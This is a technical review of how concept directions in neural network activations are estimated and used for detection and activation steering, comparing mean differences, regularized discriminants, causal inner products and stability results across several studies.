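Checking which vector is closer to a concept's true direction requires knowing that direction, which is rarely possible with text. Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *Navigating Neural Space*, solved this problem by inserting concepts into images. They printed a timestamp on 1% of the melanoma pictures in a skin cancer dataset and brightened 20% of the hand X-rays in one age group of another dataset. They also generated cartoon birds in ten classes, each identified by a single part, such as a red wing of a certain shape, while all other parts varied at random. They trained three kinds of image network on each dataset. They took the true direction to be the difference in activations between paired images that differed only in the concept.

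The study compared filters, the weight vectors of four kinds of linear classifier, with the pattern, which for two classes is the difference between their means. In the VGG16 network, the pattern had a higher cosine similarity with the true direction than a support vector machine's filter did at every convolutional layer in all three datasets, but the filter had the higher AUROC. Rescaling the features before fitting improved the filters' alignment with the true direction, but the pattern remained better aligned.

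The alignment result follows partly from how the two directions are defined. Both are differences between activations with and without the concept, but the pattern averages over images that aren't matched in other respects. Pahde and colleagues' tests of how the networks respond are more informative.

One of these tests multiplies a concept vector by the gradient of the network's output with respect to the activation. The product is the rate at which the output would change under very weak steering along the vector. The test score is the share of concept images for which the product is positive, and 0.5 means no consistent influence. The bird networks had to rely on the class-defining part because nothing else identified the class, so their scores should have been far from 0.5. In VGG16 and EfficientNet-B0, the pattern gave scores as far from 0.5 as possible, while filters gave weaker results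 and sometimes the wrong sign. In ResNet18, every vector gave a perfect score.

In another test, Pahde and colleagues retrained the networks with a penalty on the same product, to stop them responding to the inserted concept. They then measured accuracy on test images that all had the timestamp. VGG16's accuracy was 28% before the correction, between 30% and 37% after correction with filters, and 69% after correction with the pattern. With the pattern, accuracy on clean images fell only from 82% to 80%.

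The pattern did not always give the better correction. For brightness in ResNet18, a logistic filter gave 74% accuracy and the pattern 67%, possibly because other useful signals were correlated with the brightness direction. On timestamped images, the pattern raised ResNet18's accuracy to 73%, compared with at most 60% for the filters, but accuracy on clean images fell from 84% to 76%. For band-aids, which appear naturally in some of the skin pictures, all the vectors gave accuracies within three percentage points of each other in each network. Pahde and colleagues still recommend filters for deciding whether a concept is present.

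### Does the model respond along the mean difference?

The pattern describes how a concept shows up in activations, but steering depends on what the later layers do with those activations, and the two could differ. Haufe and colleagues make a similar distinction for optogenetics, where experimenters control neurons with light and observe the effect on behaviour. Interpreting such an experiment requires a model of how behaviour depends on brain activity, not just a model of how brain activity depends on the task.

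Suppose the behaviour depends on one linear reading of the activation, r·h. A push of length a along the unit vector w changes that reading by a·(r·w), which is largest when w points along r, regardless of where Δμ points. Cancelling noise in its own readings can also help a well-trained network perform well, so r could resemble Fisher's direction. If the later layers in the worked example compute the first coordinate minus 0.9 times the second, a push of length 1 changes the result by 1 along Δμ and by 1.35 along Fisher's direction. Fisher's direction is then the more efficient steering vector, and the case for Δμ would have to rest on side effects, such as those of moving the second coordinate or of producing an activation that the later layers have rarely received as input.

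Whether models respond mainly along Δμ therefore has to be tested by experiment. In Sadeghi and Becker's experiments, a simple prediction based only on the component of the steering vector along Δμ correctly identified the best steering directions in all six combinations of model and concept.

The mean difference also includes anything else that differs on average between the two sets of examples, whether or not it belongs to the concept. If the positive reviews in a dataset are longer than the negative ones, Δμ will include a component for length. Haufe and colleagues acknowledge that neither filters nor patterns can separate processes that are correlated in the data. More examples of the same kind would not help separate them, but contrastive pairs might.

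A single straight direction may also be the wrong description of a concept. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) points out that the effects of straight-line steering are less clear when a concept's representation is curved. Curvature would limit both filters and mean differences.

### Shouldn't a feature's own direction be its best probe?

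The best probe for a feature can point away from the direction v that the model uses to represent it. This is counterintuitive, because no other vector of length one has a larger dot product with v.

But the probe with the largest response to a feature doesn't give the best separation if it also responds to other things. In the heartbeat example, v is (1, 0). The heartbeat raises both sensors equally, so its direction is (1, 1). The filter (1, −1), scaled to length one, is perpendicular to that direction, so it doesn't respond to the heartbeat at all, though it responds to the signal only 71% as strongly as v does. In general, when other features vary a lot, the best probe is nearly perpendicular to their directions. It points the same way as v if v is already perpendicular to them and the remaining noise is equal in all directions.

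Whether a steering vector must be perpendicular to the other features to leave them unchanged depends on how later stages measure those features. If they take the heartbeat from the second sensor, adding (1, 0) doesn't affect their reading, whereas adding (1, −1) lowers it by 1. If they measure the heartbeat by a dot product with its own direction, (1, 1), adding (1, 0) raises the reading by 1 and adding (1, −1) leaves it unchanged, so the filter is the steering vector with fewer side effects. The activations are the same in both cases, so analyzing them alone can't determine which vector has fewer side effects.

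### The causal inner product

Converting standardized activations back to raw ones multiplies each entry of a steering vector by the standard deviation of that activation coordinate, but divides the matching probe weight by it. Whether the two vectors point in the same direction therefore depends on the coordinates. For example, Fisher's direction is always the same as the mean difference's in coordinates where Σ_W is the identity matrix.

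Park, Choe and Veitch proposed in 2024 to choose the coordinates based on how the model produces its output. Every token in a language model's vocabulary has an output vector u, and the model computes the token's logit as the dot product of u with the final activation h. The softmax function then converts the logits into probabilities. The difference between the output vectors of "queen" and "king" is a probe for gender, because its dot product with h is the log-odds of "queen" against "king". This probe comes from the model's weights and requires no labelled examples.

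*Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (2025) restates an earlier construction, which assumes that all word pairs differing only in a given concept have output vectors that differ in the same direction, g. The goal is to find the matching steering direction, which should raise the odds of the concept without affecting concepts that can vary independently of it. For example, steering gender should not change the language.

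A probe and a steering vector are linked by a matrix M that replaces the ordinary dot product of two output directions, g·g′, with gᵀMg′. This causal inner product is defined to be zero for any two concepts that can vary independently. Adding Mg to the activation therefore raises the log-odds of the concept with direction g by gᵀMg, which is positive, without changing the log-odds of an independent concept with direction g′, since g′ᵀMg is zero. Multiplying by M thus turns a probe into a steering vector. Park, Choe and Veitch use the inverse covariance of the output vectors over the whole vocabulary as M, assuming that concepts which can vary independently are also statistically independent across tokens. As *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) explains, this amounts to a change of coordinates that puts activations and output vectors in a shared space. In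 that space, a concept's probe and steering vector have the same direction.

Haufe's conversion also multiplies a filter by a matrix, but its matrix is the covariance of the activations, which describes how they vary in the data. M comes from the output weights and describes what the model does with the activations. The two conversions give the same steering vector only if both matrices map the probe to the same direction, which neither argument guarantees.

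The construction has a weakness, which its three inventors discuss in later work with Todd Nief. A push can leave the log-odds of "king" against "King" unchanged and still move probability to unrelated words, because the softmax makes all tokens compete. Park, Nief and colleagues (2026), in *The Information Geometry of Softmax*, therefore measure side effects by changes in probabilities. They call the usual practice of adding a probe to an activation a "type mismatch", and propose an alternative called dual steering. It moves the activation in small steps along

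(C + αI)⁻¹β

where β is the probe, C is the covariance of the output vectors weighted by the model's current token probabilities, and α is a small positive number. Without α, the steps trace the path that reaches a given probe score with the least change to the output distribution, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. If the probabilities of the concept and of everything else factorize, the path also disturbs the rest of the distribution least.

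α is needed because C is often singular, for instance when the model assigns nearly all the probability to one next token. The expression has the same form as the regularized discriminant direction, but heavy regularization has the opposite effect. As α grows, the step approaches β and the method becomes ordinary addition of the probe again, whereas a large λ moves the discriminant direction toward the mean difference.

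Park and colleagues tested this on Gemma-3-4B and on a model that matches images with text. In one example sentence, they steered Gemma from base verbs such as "maintain" toward third-person forms such as "maintains". When they added the probe directly, much of the probability moved to the unrelated word "to" along the way, whereas dual steering moved it from the base forms to the third-person forms. Across a wider range of concepts, dual steering preserved the rest of the distribution better.

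They also found that ordinary addition works fairly well for several concepts when the added vector is the mean difference between activations. That vector is already a displacement, so adding it involves no type mismatch. In these cases, the total probability of the word pairs that express the concept stayed nearly constant, so little of it moved to unrelated tokens, but the ranking of the other outputs could still change considerably.

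These calculations apply to the final layer, where the formula that turns activations into probabilities is known. Engineers usually steer at a middle layer, and many later layers then transform the change before the softmax. Park and colleagues leave the geometry of those layers to future research.

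## How stable are estimated directions, and does the most accurate setting stabilize them?

In the worked examples of target mismatch, the class means and covariance were known exactly. In practice they are estimated from samples, so two teams that collect separate samples of the same kind of text will get different vectors. If the vectors differ a lot, at least one team is steering mostly along noise. Choosing λ for accuracy makes the direction more stable than a weak penalty does, but less stable than the plain mean difference.

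### How much noise a mean difference contains

Suppose a dataset has n examples, half of them with the concept. Each class average is a mean over n/2 activations, so its sampling error has covariance 2Σ_W/n. The two errors are independent, so their covariances add, and the error in Δμ has covariance 4Σ_W/n. The expected squared length of that error is 4·tr(Σ_W)/n, where the trace tr(Σ_W) is the within-class variance summed over all dimensions.

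Two estimates from independent samples share the true mean difference but not the errors. Their dot product is therefore ‖Δμ‖² on average, while the squared length of each is ‖Δμ‖² plus the noise. The cosine between them is roughly

‖Δμ‖² / (‖Δμ‖² + 4·tr(Σ_W)/n)

or signal divided by signal plus noise. The cosine of each estimate with the true direction is about the square root of this, so two estimates that agree at 0.5 are each at about 0.7 from the truth. Every dimension of the activation adds noise, including those that have nothing to do with the concept.

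Suppose a dataset has 1,000 examples in 4,096 dimensions, with a squared mean difference of 16. The within-class variance is 10,000 in one direction, where the classes don't differ, and 1 in every other direction. The total variance is then 14,095 and the noise is 56.4, of which the high-variance direction contributes 40. The formula gives a cosine of 0.22.

The formula is rough here because noise along a single direction does not average out the way noise spread over thousands of directions does. The exact average cosine is about 0.29, and roughly one pair in four has a negative cosine. A score that uses absolute cosines would be a little over 0.4, partly hiding the problem because it counts two vectors pointing opposite ways along the noisy axis as agreeing.

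If the covariance is known and λ is 100, the regularized discriminant divides the ordinary directions by 101 and the noisy one by 10,100. The noisy direction gets a hundredth of the weight of the others, and its contribution to the noise falls from 40 to 0.004. The cosine rises to 16/(16 + 16.4), or 0.49. The expected direction is still exactly Δμ, because all of Δμ lies in directions with the same divisor.

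Knowing the covariance is less of an advantage here than it seems. With 1,000 examples, the sample variances in the ordinary directions would range from 0 to about 9, giving nearly equal divisors of 100 to 109. At a very small λ, the same errors would have a very large effect. At a very large λ, the noisy direction regains its weight, and the cosine is 0.38 at λ = 10,000 and 0.24 at λ = 100,000. Stability therefore doesn't always rise with λ, and can be highest at an intermediate value.

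The example favors regularization in one respect, because no part of the class difference lies along the noisy direction. If some did, λ = 100 would remove most of that part along with the noise, and the more stable vector would no longer point along the mean difference.

### RAPTOR: tuning for accuracy, then measuring stability

The most direct test of whether accurate settings are stable comes from Gao and colleagues, whose method is called RAPTOR (Ridge-Adaptive Logistic Probes). Some penalty was necessary because a linear classifier could fit the training labels without error in 152 of 168 combinations of layer and dataset.

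RAPTOR standardizes each entry of the last-token activations so that a few high-variance entries do not dominate the penalty. It chooses λ by validation accuracy from 100 logarithmically spaced values spanning six powers of ten. The search starts from the strongest penalty and moves only when accuracy improves, so ties go to the stronger penalty. RAPTOR then multiplies λ by about 0.8, the same factor as in Liu and Dobriban's correction for five-fold cross-validation, and refits on the combined training and validation data. Finally, it converts the weights for use on raw activations, so under a heavy penalty the entries of the vector approach Δμ_j/s_j² rather than the mean difference Δμ_j.

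The benchmark covered six chat models from the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families, with 3 to 70 billion parameters. The six datasets covered movie-review sentiment, statements about cities, common claims, altered facts, hate speech and sarcastic headlines. RAPTOR competed with four alternatives:

- the same probe with a fixed penalty of 1 divided by the number of training examples;
- the mean difference, with the threshold halfway between the class averages;
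- Gaussian Concept Subspace (GCS), which relies on averaging;
- xRFM, a nonlinear method.

Gao and colleagues measured stability on three of the models and all six datasets, 768 layers in total. They selected RAPTOR's λ again in each of the 20 runs that drop a random fifth of the examples. Accuracy in the table is the mean over all six models and all six datasets. Stability is the average over layers for each combination of model and dataset, and the table gives the median of the 18 combinations.

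| Method | Accuracy, all layers | Accuracy, best layer | Stability, all layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAPTOR | 81.9% | 86.6% | 0.90 |
| Fixed penalty | 78.3% | 83.6% | 0.81 |
| Mean difference | 74.7% | 82.7% | 0.99 |
| GCS | 78.5% | 84.9% | 0.95 |
| xRFM | 81.9% | 86.4% | 0.70 |

Tuning for accuracy gave a more stable direction than the fixed penalty in 15 of the 18 combinations. However, the fixed penalty was fairly weak: two thirds of RAPTOR's search range, on a logarithmic scale, was stronger, and its tie-breaking rule favoured strong penalties. Tuning probably stabilized the probes by raising λ, and a stronger fixed penalty might have done as well.

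The mean difference was the most stable method and the least accurate. Its accuracy was about 7 points lower when averaged over all layers, including many that no one would choose for a probe, and 4 points lower at the best layer. Some of that gap may come from the threshold rather than the direction, because the logistic probes fitted their offsets to the labels while the mean difference used a midpoint. Measuring AUROC instead of accuracy would have removed the effect of the threshold.

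xRFM and RAPTOR had almost the same accuracy, but their stability was 0.70 and 0.90. Some of this gap could be an artefact, since Gao and colleagues compared xRFM's directions in standardized coordinates and all the others in raw ones. At the most stable layer of each combination, the median was 1.00 when rounded for RAPTOR, GCS and the mean difference alike, though the most stable layer need not be one where the concept is easy to read or to steer.

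### Most of the agreement comes from shared examples

These scores are much higher than the cosine of 0.22 in the example, partly because any two of the reduced datasets share about four fifths of their examples, so the errors in their mean differences correlate at about 0.8. Even if the labels were random and the mean difference were pure noise, it would score about 0.8 on this test. The direction with a cosine of 0.22 between independent samples would score 0.84.

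By the same arithmetic, a score of 0.99 for the mean difference corresponds to a cosine of about 0.96 between directions estimated from independent samples. Its lowest scores, 0.93 for altered facts in two of the models, correspond to about 0.70. These conversions apply only to the mean difference, and they are rough because the scores are averages over layers. A fitted probe can score below 0.8, as xRFM did, because a small change in the data can change its solution a lot.

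Dropping examples at random also leaves the same people and places in every reduced dataset. Gao and colleagues found that this overlap affects accuracy. When they kept all statements about each subject in the same part of the data, RAPTOR's best-layer advantage over xRFM on altered facts fell from 1.94 points to 0.01. Directions would probably also look less stable in a test that dropped whole subjects.

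### A theory in which accuracy and stability cannot conflict

Gao and colleagues explain the role of λ with an idealized model. In this model, activations are Gaussian with equal variance in every direction. A true weight vector, called the teacher, sets the probability of each label through the logistic function. The number of examples n and the number of dimensions p grow together at a fixed ratio.

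In this limit, the fitted vector splits into a part of length α along the teacher's direction and a part of length σ at right angles to it. The penalty affects both. If two probes come from independent samples, their right-angled parts are nearly perpendicular to each other, so the cosine between the probes is about

α² / (α² + σ²)

which is again signal divided by signal plus noise. With α three times σ, it is 0.9. The formula assumes independent samples, whereas the stability test used overlapping ones.

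In the same model, the probe's accuracy depends on the fit only through the ratio α/σ. Accuracy and the cosine both rise with that ratio, so the λ that gives the most accurate probe also gives the most stable one. Because the model assumes equal variances, it cannot produce a stable but inaccurate method like the mean difference in their benchmark. It also assumes no correlations. Together, these assumptions make the best filter the same as the pattern, so the theory describes only sampling noise.

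Gao and colleagues checked it by training on different fractions of the data and comparing measured accuracy with a prediction based on the theory. Across 12 settings, the median rank correlation was 0.86. This is weaker support than it sounds, because they reported the correlation at whichever penalty made it highest. Since p was fixed within each setting, the test also could not separate an effect of n/p from the ordinary benefit of more examples. Finally, they tested predictions of accuracy, not stability.

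### Did the stabler direction steer better?

RAPTOR's main steering score, success on its own probe, was perfect in every setting, but a perfect score does not guarantee that the output expresses the target concept. In one sample, the model was steered from a neutral prompt toward hate speech and wrote "Understanding diverse perspectives fosters a richer and more inclusive society." The push needed to reach the target also varied widely in length, with a median between 4 and 12 depending on the setting and a maximum of 249.

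The separate test with a language-model judge is more informative. Gao and colleagues used vectors from RAPTOR and from GCS to steer the sentiment of answers to 100 neutral movie prompts, with three random seeds per prompt. The judge did not know which method had produced each answer. In the 160 of 300 cases where all the compared outputs were valid, the strength of the target sentiment on a scale from 1 to 10 was 1.74 without steering, 2.14 with GCS and 2.88 with RAPTOR. Quality and naturalness were about 7.9 for both methods.

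RAPTOR steered better than GCS although its directions were less stable, which is evidence against choosing a steering vector by stability alone. But the effect was small, about one point out of ten, and nearly half the cases dropped out. Each method also used its own probe to set its steering strength, so RAPTOR may simply have steered harder. The comparison did not include the mean difference, which was the most stable method.

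### More examples, and where the 1/N rule stops

If the problem is sampling noise, collecting more examples should solve it. By the noise formula, doubling n halves the squared error. Wenkmann and Garreau (2026), in *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, proved a similar rate for logistic regression, support vector machines and the mean difference. They studied the usual procedure in image interpretability, which contrasts a small fixed set of pictures showing a concept, such as stripes, with N random pictures. The variance of the resulting vector falls in proportion to 1/N when N is large.

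They measured it by fitting 50 vectors at each N from 10 to 300 and adding up the variances of the entries. The data included images, text, tables of census records and image–text pairs. All showed a decline of roughly this form, but the fitted curves differ in how far the decline goes. For one layer of the image network ResNet-50, the curves were:

| Estimator | Fitted variance | Value at N = 300 |
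|---|---|---|
| Mean difference | 7.24/N + 0.01 | 0.03 |
| Logistic regression | 7.71/N + 0.10 | 0.13 |
| Support vector machine | 3.01/N + 0.49 | 0.50 |

The constant at the end of each formula is the variance that would remain however many random examples were added, if the fitted curve continued to hold. For logistic regression, it makes up four fifths of the total variance at N = 300. The constant should vanish at the very large N that the theorem describes, so 300 examples may just be too few for the theorem to apply. Even so, with a few hundred examples, the mean difference follows the 1/N rule much more closely than the fitted classifiers do.

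The rule also covers only the noise from the random examples, because Wenkmann and Garreau's analysis holds the concept examples fixed. For the mean difference, their formula is tr(Σ)/N, where Σ is the covariance of the random examples. A different set of concept examples would give a different limit. If the covariance is similar in both groups, 50 concept examples and an unlimited number of random ones leave as much noise as a balanced dataset of 200 examples. In further experiments, Wenkmann and Garreau found that using more concept examples also made the vectors more stable.

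Their tests compared three penalty strengths on the census records only, and stronger regularization lowered the variance. This fits the theory, but a sum of variances measures direction less directly than a cosine does. A stronger penalty shortens the weight vectors, which by itself reduces the sum unless the vectors are first scaled to a common length.

For uses that depend on the direction itself, including steering, Wenkmann and Garreau recommend the mean difference with as many random examples as the budget allows, though they note that their analysis does not determine which method works best for these uses. They also found that a result computed from a vector can stay noisy after the vector has stabilized. One example is the kind of score Pahde and colleagues used, which measures the share of images whose output rises after a weak push along the vector. When an image's output barely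 changes, a tiny change in the vector can turn an increase into a decrease or the reverse, so the variance of the score often levels off. A steering result that counts successes above a cutoff could have the same problem.

### Equal accuracy, unequal reproducibility

Brain researchers have compared many penalty strengths on the same data, which shows what happens when the penalty is chosen for accuracy alone. Conroy, Walz and Sajda (2013), in *Fast Bootstrapping and Permutation Testing for Assessing Reproducibility and Interpretability*, trained classifiers to tell from brain scans whether a person had just heard a rare target sound or a common tone. Each of the 14 subjects contributed about 370 trials with some 52,000 voxels, the small volumes that make up a scan. The penalty forced most of the weights to zero and had two settings. They tried 1,100 pairs of values for these settings and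 fitted 100 classifiers for each pair, on different parts of the data.

They measured reproducibility by how consistently the classifiers selected the same voxels. Accuracy and reproducibility tended to rise together over the whole grid, but many of the most accurate settings had almost the same accuracy and very different reproducibility. The most accurate setting always predicted significantly better than chance, but the voxels it selected were significantly reproducible in only seven or eight of the 14 subjects, depending on whether the analysis included the brain's motor regions. For a similar task with pictures, the count was four or five. For the sounds, settings chosen for both accuracy and reproducibility were reproducible in all 14 subjects, and the average loss of accuracy was within the margin of error.

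Differences in accuracy among the best settings are often smaller than the error in measuring them, so which setting scores highest depends partly on chance. The same applies to probes whose accuracies differ by a few tenths of a point. The size of the effect may be different for probes, though, because voxel selection is all-or-nothing, so a small change in the data can replace one voxel with a neighbour that contains nearly the same information. The ridge penalty in RAPTOR instead keeps every entry of the direction and spreads the weight over correlated ones.

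A study using the regularized discriminant itself gives more support to accuracy as a guide to stability. Zhdanov, Hendler and colleagues (2007), in *Inferring Functional Brain States Using Temporal Evolution of Regularized Classifiers*, used magnetic recordings from 274 sensors to tell whether a person had just begun to see a face or a house. They had only a few dozen examples per person and tried 300 values of λ. The moment when the two classes were easiest to separate varied less across the values of λ that gave low error. In their comparison of methods, the discriminant had 14% error, against 37% for the plain mean difference, so full shrinkage would have been a poor choice for detection.

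For some of their subjects, the error was clearly lowest at one value of λ. For others, who were also harder to classify, the error hardly changed with λ. Cross-validation then gives no basis for choosing λ, although the weights still depend on it and become smoother across the scalp as it grows.

Chen, Ooi and colleagues (2023), in *Relationship between prediction accuracy and feature importance reliability*, studied this relationship in models that predict behaviour from brain scans. Feature importance measures how much each part of the scan matters for the prediction. They argue that more reliable importance estimates might have lower error, which might make predictions more accurate. This argument is plausible when noise is the main source of error. It fails when an estimate is reliable but biased for the task, as the mean difference was for classification in the RAPTOR benchmark.

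### A direction can be perfectly stable and wrong

A direction can be stable without representing the intended concept. A random vector chosen once and never re-estimated would have a stability of exactly 1. More realistically, if the mean difference between positive and negative reviews contains a component for length, collecting more reviews of the same kind makes that component more stable, because it is part of the signal in the noise formula.

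Measuring how much the steering effect itself varies avoids part of this problem. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026) trains each steering method on five different sets of 24 examples per concept, keeps the steering strength fixed, and computes how much the improvement over no steering varies. It also reports the average improvement, because a method that has no effect would show no variation either.

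A direction can be stable without being specific to its label, and comparing it with the directions for other concepts can reveal this. *Steering Follows Geometry, Not Labels* (2026) makes this comparison for emotions in a speech model, using recordings from ten speakers. It estimates each emotion's direction from five speakers and compares it with directions estimated from the other five, so that no voice contributes to both. When both directions came from the same speakers, about a third of the apparent similarity between different emotions was due to the shared voices.

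The two directions for anger, which came from entirely different speakers, had a cosine of 0.65 with each other, but anger also had a cosine of 0.60 with surprise. Happiness had a cosine of 0.60 with itself and 0.59 with surprise. Steering along directions with such narrow margins did not produce the intended emotion. Steering did produce sadness, whose cosine with itself was 0.58 higher than with the closest other emotion. Recording more speakers would presumably raise the cosine between the two anger directions, but it would also raise their cosine with surprise.

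## What happens when one family of directions is tested for both detection and steering?

The RAPTOR benchmark compared directions from different estimation methods, each with its own steering strength, so its results could not isolate how λ affects steering. Sadeghi and Becker varied only λ. They computed 14 directions from one set of examples, used each as both a probe and a steering vector, and compared the steering effects at an equal side effect. In all three models, the best direction for detecting a concept was not the best for steering it.

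### One set of examples, fourteen directions

Sadeghi and Becker tested instruction-tuned versions of LLaMA-3.1-8B, Alibaba's Qwen3.5-9B and Google's Gemma-3-12B. They probed and steered each model at one preselected layer, a little before the middle.

For truthfulness, they used the 817 TruthfulQA questions and their 5,882 true and false answers. They estimated the class averages and Σ_W from half of the questions and measured detection and steering on the other half. For sentiment, they split the Yelp reviews the same way. From each estimate they computed w_λ for 13 values of λ between 0.001τ and 1,000τ, each about three times the one before, and added the mean difference Δμ as a fourteenth direction.

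The detection score was the AUROC at the last token of each held-out text. For steering, the truthfulness score was the log-likelihood of the true answer minus that of the best false one. To score sentiment, each review was cut after 24 words and "Overall, the experience was" was added. The score then compared eight positive words, such as "great", with eight negative words, such as "terrible".

They also fixed their decision rules in advance. They compared plateaus instead of single peaks because neighbouring values of λ often perform about equally well. A plateau contains the best direction and every direction whose result is within one standard error of the best result. They counted the two tasks as different only if at least one end of the steering plateau lay at a larger λ than the matching end of the detection plateau, and neither end lay at a smaller λ.

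Another rule tested whether any direction in the family steers better than Δμ. The λ whose direction steered best on one half of the held-out data had to beat Δμ by at least 10% on the other half, with a 95% interval that excluded zero. The second half was needed because the best of 14 noisy results usually looks better than it is on the data used to pick it.

### Why the side effect has to be equal

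Two steering vectors of the same length can disturb a model to very different degrees, so Sadeghi and Becker compared directions at the same level of side effect. They applied each direction at six strengths, and at each strength they measured the steering effect on the held-out prompts and the side effect K, the divergence on 200 neutral sentences. The reference level was the K that Δμ causes at a strength of 0.1, or 0.01 in Gemma. They estimated each direction's steering effect at that level by interpolating between the two neighbouring strengths with K just below and just above it.

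They interpolated in √K because the side effect, K, grows with the square of the strength when pushes are small. Suppose the budget for K is 0.0016. A direction has a K of 0.0009 and a steering effect of 0.20 at one strength, and a K of 0.0036 and a steering effect of 0.40 at the next. The square roots of these K values are 0.03 and 0.06. The square root of the budget is 0.04, a third of the way between them, so the interpolated steering effect at the budget is about 0.27.

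The budgets were between 0.0013 and 0.0028 nats, which allows only weak steering. If a model gives two tokens a 50% probability each, a budget of 0.0013 nats is enough to raise one of them to about 52.5%.

Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026), in *SteerCheck*, explain with a short formula why side effects are a better basis for comparison than lengths. For a small push of length a along w,

K ≈ ½a²·wᵀFw

where F is the Fisher information, a matrix that describes how sensitive the model's output distribution is to a push in each direction. If g is the gradient of the behaviour with respect to the activation, the steering effect is about a·(g·w). At a given budget K it is therefore

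√(2K)·(g·w)/√(wᵀFw)

If two unit vectors both have g·w = 1, but wᵀFw is 1 for the first and 4 for the second, they steer equally well at equal length, but the second causes four times the side effect. Shortening the second vector until its side effect matches the first's halves its steering effect.

By this formula, the best direction for a given budget is proportional to F⁻¹g. Park and colleagues' dual steering follows this direction at the final layer, apart from its small stabilizing term. The directions w_λ depend only on labelled activations, not on F or g, so the best direction in the family may not be the best steering vector available, and no theorem guarantees that it lies near Δμ.

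### Detection peaks near τ, steering well beyond it

In all six combinations of model and concept, detection was best near λ = τ, with an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98. At Δμ, the AUROC fell to between 0.60 and 0.89. Steering was strongest with λ between 10τ and 316τ, and the detection and steering plateaus did not overlap in any combination.

For truthfulness, reusing the best probe, the direction at τ, for steering would have given only 21% to 64% of the effect of Δμ. In LLaMA, steering along Δμ raised the log-likelihood margin by 0.33, which multiplies the odds of the true answer against the best false one by 1.4. The direction at τ raised the margin by 0.07, multiplying the same odds by 1.07. No direction met the rule for beating Δμ, although one in Qwen came close with a gain of 9.6%.

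For sentiment, the best probe steered about as well as Δμ, the standard steering vector, with 0.99 to 1.11 times its effect. The strongest directions were between these two, and the λ chosen on one half of the held-out data gave 27% to 56% more effect than Δμ on the other half. Reusing the sentiment probe for steering would therefore have matched the standard vector but missed a better direction.

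Detection and steering results differed most in Gemma. Its mean-difference direction detected truthfulness not much better than guessing, with an AUROC of 0.60, but steering with it raised the margin by 0.56, more than steering with LLaMA's did.

Sadeghi and Becker also steered toward "unknown", the concept that mostly separates questions a model declines from questions it gets right. They measured how many uncertain errors became abstentions, counting an error as uncertain if the model repeated the wrong answer in at most two of five further samples. In LLaMA, steering with Δμ converted 44% of these errors, and steering with the probe direction converted 32%. The rates were 30% and 28% in Qwen, and 18% for both directions in Gemma. The choice of direction mattered much less for this concept, at least in Qwen and Gemma.

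### Matching the texts

In the main experiment, the sentiment probe read up to 120 words of a review, but steering began after the shortened review and its added phrase. For truthfulness, the steering prompt contained an instruction that the probe's texts lacked. Detection and steering might have favoured different directions just because their texts differed. Sadeghi and Becker therefore repeated the experiment using the same texts for both tasks. The sentiment prompts were identical, and the truthfulness texts shared a question-and-answer template without the instruction. The table gives ranges over the three models. Its last column compares Δμ with the direction chosen on the other half of the held-out data.

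| Concept and texts | Detection plateau | Steering plateau | Effect at τ, relative to Δμ | Chosen direction, relative to Δμ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness, original | 0.3τ to 3τ | 32τ to 316τ | 0.21 to 0.64 | 1.01 to 1.10 |
| Truthfulness, matched | 0.3τ to 3τ | 3τ to 316τ | 0.19 to 1.30 | 1.04 to 1.87 |
| Sentiment, original | τ to 3τ | 10τ to 32τ | 0.76 to 1.00 | 1.27 to 1.56 |
| Sentiment, matched | 3τ to 32τ | 10τ to Δμ | 0.22 to 0.54 | 0.99 to 1.31 |

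Within each model, steering still worked best at a larger λ than detection did. The advantage of intermediate directions for sentiment, however, disappeared in LLaMA and Gemma and shrank in Qwen. The control is imperfect because it also shortened the texts used to derive the sentiment directions, which lowered the best AUROC by about 0.02.

The high truthfulness ratios in the matched control, 1.30 and 1.87, both come from Gemma. Without the instruction, the effect of Gemma's Δμ fell from 0.56 to 0.19, so the other directions look strong mainly because Δμ had become weak. Still, in this case the direction at τ, one of Gemma's best probes, steered better than the mean difference.

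A mean difference can contain components that are useless for steering, and removing them can help. In *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026) deliberately introduced such a component by building training sets for ten concepts in which about 90% of the examples came from one group of topics. A steering vector computed from plain averages then had a cosine similarity of 0.85 with the topic direction, and its score for steering and text quality fell by 46%. The score fell by 12% when they filtered the vector to keep only directions along which the target concept's activations vary more than those of other concepts.

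This filter, like adding λ to the covariance, reduces the parts of Δμ along which activations vary for unrelated reasons, though the two operations are not identical. In the Yelp experiment, the full reviews may have added components to Δμ that did not help with steering at the steering prompt, and an intermediate λ may have suppressed them. That would explain why most of the advantage vanished when the texts matched.

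### Other layers, budgets and ways of pushing

Sadeghi and Becker repeated the original experiment at ten depths in each model, using six of the 14 directions. Steering favoured a larger λ in 59 of the 60 combinations of layer, model and concept. The exception was truthfulness at layer 4 of LLaMA, where Δμ did not steer at all. The plateaus overlapped in four of the 59, which the rule allowed. Results from ten layers of one model, tested on the same questions, are far from independent.

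For sentiment, an intermediate direction beat Δμ at every layer where Δμ steered. However, the sweep used the unmatched texts, so this result doesn't overturn the matched control, in which the advantage disappeared. For truthfulness, an intermediate direction met the rule at nine of the 30 combinations of model and layer, but not at the layers chosen in advance. At two high layers in Gemma, the direction that looked best on the first half of the data pushed the answers the wrong way on the second half.

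The sweep also showed that detection accuracy is a poor guide to which layer to steer. In LLaMA, the best truthfulness probe still had an AUROC of 0.94 at layer 28, but the effect of Δμ on the margin had fallen from 0.46 at layer 10 to 0.01 there. This happened even though the side-effect budget at layer 28 was nearly five times the one at layer 14.

Changing the budget made less difference. Sadeghi and Becker reread their saved curves at budgets from a quarter to four times the original. The best steering direction was at 3τ or beyond in every combination, and for truthfulness the direction at τ had at most 72% of the effect of Δμ. They did not calculate confidence intervals for this check.

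Finally, they replaced addition with a rotation that turns the activation toward the steering direction without changing its length. A gate reduces the rotation, sometimes to zero, for activations that already point toward the direction. In the four combinations where rotation could reach the budget, steering again worked best with a larger λ than detection did. For sentiment in LLaMA and Qwen, the gate stayed mostly closed, and there was no valid comparison.

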